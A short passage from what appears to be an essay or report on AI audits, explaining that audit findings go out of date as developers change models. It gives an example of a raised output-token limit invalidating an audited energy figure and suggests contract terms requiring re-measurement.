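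Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. For example, if a developer raises a model's output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, an audited energy figure may no longer describe the service. A buyer's contract could require a new measurement after any such change, and let the buyer leave if the developer does not provide one.
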